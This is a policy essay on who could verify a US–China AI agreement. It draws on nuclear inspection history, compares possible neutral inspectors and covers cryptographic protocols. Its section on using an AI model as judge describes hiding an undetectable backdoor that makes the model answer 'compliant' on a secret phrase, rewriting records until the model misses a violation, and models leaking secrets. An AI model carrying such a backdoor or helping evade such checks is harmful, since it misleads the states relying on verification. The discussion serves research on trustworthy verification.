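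The inspectors watched the gates. When a vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could measure it and, under agreed rules, look inside. Each government relied on its own inspectors and assumed that the other's were partisan, so neither had to believe that the inspectors were neutral. Each side also hosted the other's inspectors, so any trick that one tried at Votkinsk or Magna would give the other a reason to respond in kind.

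For AI, gate inspection would work better at the few factories that make advanced chips than at data centres, because chips have to leave through a gate, while a finished model can be sent over a network.

New START, which limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, relied on similar exchanges. Each state could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors at a missile base could count the warheads on a chosen missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design. Inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was non-nuclear. A joint commission discussed disputes, and no one outside it could impose a resolution.

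This system lasted only while both governments wanted it. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. The INF Treaty had ended in 2019 after a dispute over a Russian missile. An outside inspectorate might not have lasted longer, since a host country can also expel international inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002.

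### The information barrier and its double trust problem

Missile treaties counted large objects, so they could avoid the most sensitive secrets. Checking a warhead itself means measuring radiation that could reveal its design. In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find out whether the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning the weapons' design. This mattered because many of the agency's inspectors come from states without nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers have promised not to help such states acquire them.

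Their answer was an information barrier, a device that makes a secret measurement and shows only whether the result meets an agreed test. In this case, a detector would record the radiation from a closed container. A computer inside the device would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons grade and whether it exceeded a set amount. The inspector would see a green light if all three answers were yes and a red light otherwise.

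If the inspector supplies this device, the host may refuse to bring it near a warhead, fearing that a hidden memory or transmitter will leak the measurement. If the host supplies it, the inspector has little reason to believe the light, since a hidden switch could turn it green for a fake. The inspector also cannot take the device home and examine it after it has measured a real weapon, because the host will want to keep it in case it has stored something secret.

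Making several copies of the device eases this problem. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices to a design both sides have approved. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes five others home to dismantle. If the host has tampered with one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement and a 50% chance that it will be among the five. Tampering with two would slightly lower the host's chance of cheating undetected, to about 9%, and make detection more likely. The host can keep the device that measured the weapon, because the inspector's confidence comes from dismantling the five.

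The calculation assumes that experts would recognise a tampered device when they dismantled it, and that the host could not swap devices after the choice. Simple electronics make tampering easier to recognise, and seals and cameras help prevent swaps. Inspectors can also test the chosen device on a known radioactive source before the measurement. None of these steps is easy when the hidden change might be a few transistors on a chip.

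Britain and Norway tested these ideas in exercises that began in 2007. In 2009 they reversed their real roles, with Norwegians playing the state with nuclear weapons and British experts playing inspectors from a state without them. The two teams designed an information barrier together. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, which let them discuss the results freely. Joint design gave each side more confidence than a device from either alone would have, but it remained difficult to prove that the device in the room was exactly the one they had designed. The two countries were also allies with little to gain by cheating.

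The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with prototype equipment and a model legal agreement that neither the United States nor Russia put into force. Researchers have since tried to replace the computer in the barrier with measurements that never record the secret. The barrier would have a harder task in an AI agreement, because checking training runs would involve processing far more complex data than a radiation detector does.

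### When did outside bodies work?

The table sets out who did each job in the arrangements that actually operated.

| Arrangement | Observers | Data holders | Judges | Enforcers | Accepted by both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean commission, 1953–56 | Four states, two chosen by each side | The commission and both commands | An evenly split military commission | Each side | In the text, but not in practice |
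| UNSCOM, 1991–98 | UN teams with borrowed experts | UNSCOM and, reportedly, the United States | Security Council | Security Council, and American and British air strikes | Iraq had little choice |
| IAEA | Agency staff | The agency | Board of 35 governments | Security Council | Widely, but nuclear powers choose their own sites |
| OPCW | OPCW staff | OPCW | Member states, and staff in Syrian cases | Member states and Security Council | Yes, for declared stocks |
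| Test-ban network | Stations in many countries | All members | Each state | Each state | Yes for monitoring, but the treaty is not in force |
| INF and New START | The two rivals | The two rivals | The two rivals | The two rivals | They used no third party |

Outside observers did best when they had a narrow, technical task and the states could check their work. The test-ban network allows the most checking, because a member can repeat the analysis. Permanent staff also did better than delegations from states with a stake in the result. Agreement among the great powers helped too. The IAEA draws much of its strength from their shared interest in stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but that interest would not help it restrain the great powers themselves.

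Treaty bodies had more trouble judging what happened than observing it. Russia accepted OPCW inspectors at its own chemical weapons stocks but objected when the organization's staff named who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The Korean commission could see aircraft on an airfield and still fail to produce a report. Members have less to disagree about when a body's job is to publish measurements and it doesn't have to reach a verdict.

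No great power has let a third party control, or even routinely inspect, nuclear weapons it still relied on. The American offer of 1946 came closest, but it would have taken effect in stages, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the last one. Chemical weapons are the main exception to the wider pattern, but both states had already decided to give them up. In the 1990s the United States also placed some weapons material under IAEA inspection, but its armed forces no longer needed that material, and it was in forms that revealed no weapon designs.

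This record does not prove that great powers would always refuse a third party. They could learn most of what they needed to know about each other's missiles from satellites and reciprocal inspections, so they never had to choose between a third party and no agreement. With AI they might have to, because neither method works as well for data centres. Much would depend on whether the two states saw their largest training runs as more like surplus chemical shells or more like missiles on alert.

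A duty to declare training runs is less demanding than any of the disarmament treaties were, and New START provides a precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and Russia sent more than 25,000 notices directly to each other about the movement and status of their weapons. Each used its own satellites and inspectors to look for anything the notices left out.

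## Who could be neutral between rival AI powers?

Governments and researchers have suggested several outside bodies that might check compliance with an AI agreement, from a UN agency to the companies that make the chips. Most could do part of the work, but it is harder to find one that understands advanced AI well enough to be useful and that neither the United States nor China has reason to fear.

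### Four tests

*Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) argues that governments set up international organisations, rather than only dealing with one another directly, because these bodies can be centralised and independent. A centralised body has permanent staff and equipment, so governments do not each have to duplicate its work. An independent body can act on its own authority within agreed limits, so it can supply information that neither side would believe from the other.

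For an AI agreement, centralisation is valuable only if the staff are competent. They must be able to tell whether a cluster has used 10^26 operations on one model and keep up as training methods change. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* concludes that governing bodies will need strong technical expertise to follow breakthroughs in AI. Independence means that neither state owns the body, chooses its findings or can cut off something it needs to operate.

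Because the two states are rivals, the body must meet two more requirements. It must keep secrets from spies and from its own members, and both governments must continue to accept it, since either can expel its staff.

The tests conflict. Most people who understand the largest training runs work for American or Chinese laboratories, so a more competent body tends to be less independent. A body that governments accept may also be less independent, because each government prefers one that it can influence. The table gives a rough judgment of six candidates.

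| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Safe custody of secrets | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agency | Would have to build it | Good on paper | Doubtful | United States opposed |
| Third state | Limited | Depends on its ties to each rival | Doubtful | Likelier as host than as inspector |
| AI safety institutes | High | Low, since each serves a government | Good for their own side's secrets | China outside the network |
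| Chip and cloud companies | High for hardware | Low | Good for customers they favour | Low |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | High | Depends on who appoints them | Depends on their contracts | Two American companies have agreed |
| AI model | Rising quickly | Depends on who trained it | Potentially the best | Untested |

### Why might states disbelieve a peacemaker?

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that states have good reason to doubt a body that might seem neutral because its only stake in the dispute is wanting peace.

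In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it would not. The warning was true, but Haig wanted Argentina to withdraw, so he would have had reason to give it even if he had thought Britain was bluffing. In 1999 Russian officials told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a NATO ground invasion seriously. Russia sympathised with Serbia, so it had little reason to exaggerate the threat, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd notes a competing account, in which Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and the threat of invasion mattered little.

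A mediator who wants only to prevent war has the same problem as Haig, but with both sides. He can make war less likely by telling each side that the other is determined to fight, because whoever believes him will demand less. But both sides know he would say this whether or not it was true.

An inspectorate committed to preserving an AI agreement might similarly report compliance when it had doubts. Suppose State A thinks there is a 20% chance that State B is cheating, and the inspectors would find 90% of violations and never raise a false alarm. If they report everything they find, a clean report should lower State A's estimate to about 2%. If they suppress half of their findings, the estimate should fall only to about 12%, and if they would never report a violation, it should stay at 20%. State A cannot be sure whether the inspectors report everything they find, so even an honest inspectorate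 will struggle to reassure it.

Kydd's remedy is a mediator on the listener's own side, who has no motive to urge needless concessions. An inspectorate could apply this idea by including experts from both states. State A would have more reason to believe that State B was complying if State A's own expert had examined the evidence. The experts could examine the same evidence but report separately, since the Korean armistice commission shows the risk of requiring them to agree on a joint report.

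*When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) argues that partisanship helps less when the mediator's job is to build trust between two parties. In a single encounter, the mediators who succeed care about the issue, hold a moderate position on it and are not too averse to conflict. Those who are biased towards one side or interested only in cooperation fail. However, a mediator who wants to protect a reputation for honesty can succeed despite a limited amount of bias or indifference. This favours a permanent inspectorate, because the exposure of one false report would make all its future reports worthless.

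*A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, argues that democratic mediators risk more by lying, because a free press is more likely to expose them. By this reasoning, the most credible inspectors might come from democracies such as Japan or Germany, but China would probably see those countries as America's allies.

### A UN agency modelled on the IAEA

A new UN agency could have permanent inspectors who answered to the organisation rather than to their home governments. At first, it would be short of technical expertise. Universities and government laboratories in many countries train nuclear engineers, whereas a few companies hold most of the practical knowledge of very large training runs, and they pay far more than the UN does. Like any third party that holds both sides' secrets, the agency would also attract spies.

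The IAEA and the OPCW attract members partly by helping them use nuclear energy and chemistry peacefully, and an AI agency could share safe applications of AI in the same way. That might persuade smaller countries to join, but it offers little to the two states that already lead in AI.

American opposition is a larger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The day before, President Trump had promised the General Assembly an AI system that everyone could trust to verify the ban on biological weapons. The administration therefore objected to international authority over AI, not to international verification as such. In February 2026, in a vote of 117 to 2, only the United States and Paraguay opposed the membership of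 a new UN scientific panel on AI, although the panel has no power to inspect anything. On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

China speaks more favourably of international bodies, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with developing countries, and did not propose that it inspect data centres. A year later, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. Americans would no more accept an inspectorate founded and hosted by China as neutral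 than the Chinese would accept one in Washington.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, puts a coalition led by the United States and China at the centre instead. Both powers would find this easier to accept because they would be in charge. But if they disagreed about a suspected violation, the parties to the dispute would also be leading the coalition.

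### A third state, and the Crypto AG affair

A neutral country could host the inspectorate or lend it inspectors. Switzerland is an obvious choice, but its neutrality once provided cover for one of the most successful intelligence operations of the Cold War.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein. The two agencies weakened the machines so that they could read the messages governments sent with them. The German service sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA owned the company until 2018. The Washington Post and two broadcasters, Germany's ZDF and Switzerland's SRF, revealed the full story in February 2020.

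Most of the company's staff knew nothing about the scheme, so interviewing them would not have exposed it. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and questioned him for nine months, but he did not know who owned his employer. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company and that it sold weakened machines.

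The Soviet Union and China, which most needed to be suspicious, never bought the machines, apparently because they suspected the company's ties to the West. Customers such as Iran and Argentina trusted the company too much because it was Swiss. An AI agreement would have to satisfy governments as wary as the Soviet Union and China were, and they will want to know who designed the inspectors' equipment and who could alter it, wherever the inspectorate is based.

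Crypto AG was a private company, so its case does not prove that Swiss officials would be biased inspectors. But a country's neutrality also depends on whether rivals accept it. In 2022, after Switzerland adopted European sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia said Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow.

A third state may also depend on one of the rivals for chips. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including Switzerland and Singapore, could import. It dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A country that wants American chips would still think carefully before finding the United States in breach, and one that trades heavily with China would have similar reason to be careful about ruling against China.

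Hosting requires less trust than judging. The host provides land, electricity, visas and legal immunity, while the two rivals bring their own experts and equipment. A neutral data centre could work this way. If the host proved unreliable, the rivals could take their experts elsewhere, though they would have to assume that the host had tried to eavesdrop on them.

### National AI safety institutes

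Several governments now have institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before companies release them. In November 2024 ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, held the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. These institutes have much of the competence that a UN agency would lack, but China does not belong to the network. Chinese research organisations formed a counterpart in February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

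Each institute belongs to a government with its own interests. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The US commerce secretary said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may have been accurate, but China could hardly regard the institute as neutral after the American government had used its findings to recommend American products.

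The institutes could still agree on methods of measurement. If American and Chinese teams ran the same test on the same openly available model, they could compare results without exposing a secret one. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends limited exchanges on testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Official talks could cover the sensitive subjects, and non-governmental experts could meet to discuss the rest.

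Cooperation on safety can leak useful knowledge, for example if a test shows a rival how to bring out a dangerous ability. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares areas of research by how much they might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It concludes that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation. The institutes could therefore help design an inspection system even if neither side would accept the other's institute as inspector.

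### Chip makers and cloud companies

Chip makers know where they sent their products and can build monitoring into them. Cloud companies already measure how much computing each customer uses. No inspection agency could match this knowledge, but both rivals have reasons to distrust these companies.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill that would require such chips to reveal their location. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did.

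China may have had commercial motives, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Even so, the dispute exposed a difficulty for verification. A chip that reports its location could help both states confirm a declaration, but it could also help one of them enforce an embargo or choose targets.

The American government also relies on these companies to carry out its policy. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from an American research institute, finds that the agency enforcing the controls has a small budget and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, but even that would leave it short of resources. IAPS therefore considers checks that rely on private companies the most practical. However, a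 company becomes harder for China to accept as a neutral witness the more it helps the United States enforce these controls.

Cloud companies face a similar conflict. American law can compel them to hand over data they store abroad, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones would only reverse the problem. The United States has restricted Huawei's access to American technology since 2019 and would not rely on Huawei's word about what a Chinese data centre was doing.

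The companies are more useful as sources of evidence that others can compare. Suppose a manufacturer records the sale of 10,000 chips, the buyer declares 8,000 and inspectors count 8,000. The inspectors then know to ask about the missing 2,000. To hide them, the buyer would need the manufacturer to change its records, which might then no longer match those of its suppliers.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

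On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing AI development. One of its proposals was for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and according to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that his company, OpenAI, would do the same.

An evaluator who works in a laboratory can learn things that a visiting inspector would miss. Staff may discuss a large training run, reserve chips for it and prepare the data weeks before it starts. Knowledge of these preparations could give a rival the early warning that an agreement to declare training runs is supposed to provide.

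But the proposal was not intended to reassure China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's view that slowing down safely requires keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Even if evaluators reported how quickly American laboratories were advancing, they could not say when the United States would feel far enough ahead to accept a limit.

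Who appoints the evaluators also matters. A company could choose sympathetic ones, limit what they may publish or end their contracts. The American government would probably treat evaluators chosen by the Chinese government as spies, and China would fear the same of Americans in its laboratories. As a compromise, each state could accept evaluators from its own country and let its rival question them under agreed rules. But these evaluators would risk prosecution at home if they disclosed too much, and they could not see secret military projects or any laboratory that had not admitted them.

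### Could an AI model be the judge?

People remember what they see, and a rival can bribe or threaten them. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model that retains no data as the third party. Two parties agree on a model, a question, the data it may receive and the answers it may give. Each puts its private data into a sealed system, the model answers, and the system erases everything except the answer.

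One of their examples is close to arms control. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its other secrets. The model reads the company's code and may answer only "yes" or "no". In an AI agreement, a model could read a laboratory's code, schedules and computing records and report whether they showed an undeclared run.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for a model to serve as the trusted third party. The model must keep no memory of what it reads. Information must flow only along the agreed path, and the parties must be able to verify this. The model must also be capable and trustworthy enough for the task. They describe an imaginary device that would come close to meeting these conditions. It has a fixed model built into hardware, which the parties X-ray and compare with its blueprints. A metal enclosure blocks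 radio signals, the memory is wiped after each use, and the only permitted outputs are the numbers from 1 to 10. They accept that existing technology meets the three conditions only in part.

Their own test of competence went badly. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, a thousand small networks of points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether every pair of connected points had different colours. The model was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. Newer models are much better, so the score is weak evidence of what a model could do today. Gemini did better at writing a program to check the colourings than at checking them itself. Similarly, an ordinary program could add up the operations in a training run, leaving the AI model to judge less precise questions, such as whether two declared runs were really a single run.

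Duddu and He (2026) built a working version in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They ran language models on confidential computing hardware, which hides data from the machine's operator and attests which program ran. They found that the hardware alone was not enough, because a model can repeat a secret in its answer. They therefore trained the model to resist questions designed to extract secrets and added a monitor that rewrites answers when it detects a leak.

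Their design still requires everyone to trust the chip maker, such as Intel or Nvidia. To check the system, a user sends it a fresh random number. The chip replies with that number and a fingerprint of the program, signed with a secret key built into the hardware. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old reply. But a manufacturer that had kept a copy of the key could sign a false reply. The system has no way to check the manufacturer's honesty and must assume it, which makes the manufacturer the "root of trust". China's dispute with Nvidia was about this kind of trust. Duddu and He also exclude attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, which intelligence agencies would be well equipped to try.

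A country that trains an AI judge could secretly rig it. In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a model that sorts inputs into categories can hide a backdoor in it that no practical amount of questioning would reveal. The judge might therefore pass every test and still answer "compliant" when the input contained a secret phrase.

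Publishing the model would let both states examine it, and Shumailov and colleagues note that users need an open model to fully check what is running. But they also warn that open models make it easier to prepare deceptive inputs. A state with its own copy could rewrite its records thousands of times until the model failed to detect a violation. Keeping the model secret would prevent this, but would require someone to hold it.

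Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their system replaces one trusted third party with another. They argue that it requires less trust because the parties rely on the system's design rather than on someone's promise of discretion. This is a real advantage for keeping secrets but a smaller one for judging, because a bare "yes" or "no" has the drawbacks of any unexplained verdict, and letting the model explain its answer would create more opportunities for secrets to leak.

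### Checking the laboratories or checking the regulators

An outside body can verify an agreement directly or indirectly. In direct verification, it examines the laboratories' records, chips or models itself. In indirect verification, each state's own regulator does this, and the outside body checks whether the regulator is doing its job. Civil aviation already uses the indirect method. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits governments' safety oversight, and the governments inspect their airlines. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar body for civilian AI, which would certify countries instead of companies.

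Some of the necessary law already exists. A California act of 2025 imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the example of the two states. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the act relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose evidence about the risks, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. A foreign auditor could ask whether officials had received the reports and investigated the doubtful ones, without seeing any of the models.

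This protects secrets well, but it works best when the government wants to catch violations. Aviation regulators generally do, because no country wants its aircraft to crash. In a race for advanced AI, the government may itself order a secret training run and tell the regulator to ignore it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace external oversight, and a state that reports on itself through its own regulator raises the same concern. The California act also does not cover the federal government's military projects.

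Argentina and Brazil combined rival inspectors with an outside agency. Both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1991 they created a joint agency to account for their nuclear material. Brazilian inspectors check Argentine facilities, Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, and the IAEA carries out its own checks. Each government can therefore hear from its own nationals about the other's facilities, and the IAEA's checks reassure other countries that the two are not covering for each other. The arrangement followed years of improving relations, and by then neither government was pursuing a bomb.

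A mixed system for AI might rely on regulators to oversee ordinary commercial laboratories and reserve direct inspection for the largest computing clusters. Auditing the regulators might be enough if neither state had much to gain by cheating, but not if either expected a decisive lead from one secret training run.

### What have Washington and Beijing accepted so far?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to let anyone check what they do. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this with official talks about military AI.

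A broader dialogue came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) pointed out. In late September, after Xi visited Washington, both governments published an agreement to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed on the American term.

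On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency said more vaguely that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

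No third party could judge compliance with the Shenzhen understanding, because there is no agreed text to apply. The incident channel is a more practical place to start. Two states that agreed to declare large training runs could send their declarations through such a channel, much as the United States and Russia exchanged notices about missiles. The channel would provide no way to check whether the declarations were true.

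Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper on how the two states might verify commitments about AI safety. They first turn broad aims into specific claims that someone could check. For example, "our AI is safe" is too vague to verify, while "we have trained no undeclared model with more than 10^26 operations" is at least definite. They then discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

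Oversight relies on people and institutions, proof on mathematical evidence, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres themselves. Nearly all the candidates for a neutral body belong to oversight. Proof and infrastructure could reduce what that body sees and decides, giving it fewer ways to betray either side. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a related case for tests that third parties can repeat, supported by cryptography that reveals nothing about a model's weights or data. He is more open to outside checking than the Chinese government was in Chatham House's account, though a scholar's article does not commit the government to anything.

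Shih and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, involving officials and industry. They also want the two countries to develop the technology in ways that both trust. Joint development would let each side's engineers learn how the equipment works before either government relies on it, whereas Crypto AG's customers had to accept what the company told them about its machines.

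## Can cryptography replace the third party?

Cryptography can give two parties who distrust each other some of the results that an honest intermediary would have given them. Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imagined honest party who receives everyone's secret data, carries out an agreed calculation and tells each participant only the result. In a real protocol, the participants exchange messages directly. The protocol is secure if a cheating participant can learn or change only what they could have learned or changed with the imagined party in place.

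This standard is high, but it does not require the inputs to be true. If a state gave the imagined party a false number of chips, that party would use it in the calculation, and so would a secure protocol.

### Whose total is larger?

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without revealing their wealth. Two states could compare their stocks of AI chips in the same way. Suppose each has one, two, three or four million chips, and they want to learn only whether State A has more than State B. A method that grew out of Yao's work, the garbled circuit, has five steps:

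1. State A makes up eight random keys, one for each total that either state might have.
2. It draws up a table with a row for each of the 16 possible pairs of totals. In each row it writes the right answer, "A has more" or "A does not have more", and encrypts it with the two keys for that pair. It shuffles the rows and sends the table to State B.
3. It also sends the key for its own total. The keys are random, so State B cannot tell which total this one stands for.
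4. State B obtains the key for its own total by "oblivious transfer", a procedure that lets it take one of four keys without State A learning which, and without State B seeing the other three.
5. State B's two keys open exactly one row. It reads the answer and tells State A.

If State A has three million chips and State B has two million, State B learns that State A has three or four million, which it could also have worked out from the imagined party's answer. A single table would be far too large for realistic numbers, so the states would use many small ones, in which each row contains a key to the next table instead of an answer. Any calculation can be broken up like this, and the general technique is called secure multi-party computation.

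State A could still cheat by filling in the table falsely, so that it learned from the answer whether State B had exactly two million chips. In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how any number of parties could carry out any calculation together. At every step, each party proves that it has followed the rules, without revealing its secrets.

The guarantees are strongest when most participants are honest. Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that a network can then calculate any function of its members' private data and reveal only the result. Between two states, there is no honest majority if one cheats. *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* shows that honest participants can still avoid accepting a wrong result, but they cannot stop the cheats from withdrawing.

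They also can't stop a state from lying about its own total. State A could even ask for the comparison repeatedly and enter a different total each time. If it knew State B's total to within a million chips, 20 comparisons would reveal the exact number, because each would halve the range.

### Fixing a number without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment ties a state to one number. State A joins its chip total to a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a short string and that nobody knows how to reverse. It publishes the string. If it later reveals the total and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string. The random number prevents State B from discovering the total early by trying every plausible total until one matches.

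*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) formally defines binding as the requirement that an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of finding two different messages with the same commitment. A state that committed to its training records every day therefore could not rewrite them before an inspection.

Whether a commitment is binding depends on the hash function, and a state may suspect one that its rival designed. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the US National Security Agency had put a backdoor in a published standard for generating random numbers. The two states could make each commitment twice, once with an American hash function and once with a Chinese one. A state would then have to break both functions at once to change its data afterwards, although a weakness in either might reveal the data.

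### Comparing warheads without seeing them

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s for digital data (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a physical version, which would confirm that an object is the same kind of warhead as a reference warhead without revealing the design.

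Neutrons pass through the object and form countable bubbles in an array of detectors. An ordinary exposure would produce a picture of the warhead's interior. To prevent this, the host secretly loads every detector with bubbles beforehand, making a "negative" of the picture. The host preloads 1,500 bubbles where a genuine warhead would add 3,500, and 4,000 where it would add 1,000. After the exposure, every detector contains about 5,000. The inspector learns nothing from this blank picture because he could have drawn it himself without visiting the site.

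If the host substitutes a fake, it produces uneven counts when the negative of a genuine warhead is behind it. The host might prepare a special negative to match the fake, but the inspector decides at random which of two preloaded arrays goes behind which object. Half the time, the special array ends up behind the reference warhead, exposing the cheating. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, since the host would have to escape detection by chance in every round.

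No instrument records the design, so the inspection depends less on an information barrier. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers make equipment more complex and harder to certify. The 2014 results came from computer simulations. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later showed they could compare physical objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

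The method establishes only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, every identical fake will pass, so the inspector needs some other reason to trust the reference, such as having picked it at random from a deployed missile.

### From warheads to computations

Proofs about computations also rely on a random choice that the prover cannot foresee. The prover records every intermediate result and commits to the whole record, encoded so that even one false entry would change most of the encoded version. The verifier then picks random points in the encoded version, and the prover supplies the values there, with proof that they belong to the committed record. If the values fit the rules of the computation, the record is almost certainly correct. Random numbers mixed into the record keep these values from revealing the actual intermediate results.

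The prover can also derive the random points from a hash of its own commitment, so nobody has to send them. The proof is then a file that anyone can check at any later time without the model's weights (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). Each government could write its own checking software, and an injured state could show the file to its allies.

Some systems with very short proofs still need a trusted party, because setting them up requires a secret number and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Rival states would probably do better with systems built on hash functions, such as Solberg's, which need no such secret but produce much larger proofs.

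### What two rivals cannot do alone

Suppose the two states toss a coin to decide which of State A's two data centres inspectors will visit. State A commits to 0 or 1, State B announces 0 or 1, and State A opens its commitment. If the numbers match, the inspectors go to the first site, and otherwise to the second. The result is fair if both states finish. But State A knows the result before it opens its commitment, so if it dislikes the result, it can claim a technical fault instead of opening it. If State B then tosses a coin of its own to choose the site, State A gets the site it prefers 75% of the time.

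In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (1986), Cleve proved that no protocol can completely remove this advantage if at least half of the participants may cheat. Beimel, Omri and Orlov state Cleve's result precisely in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*: in any protocol with r rounds, the cheating participants can bias the outcome by an amount of order 1/r. Stronger encryption does not help, because a participant can cheat just by following the rules and choosing when to stop.

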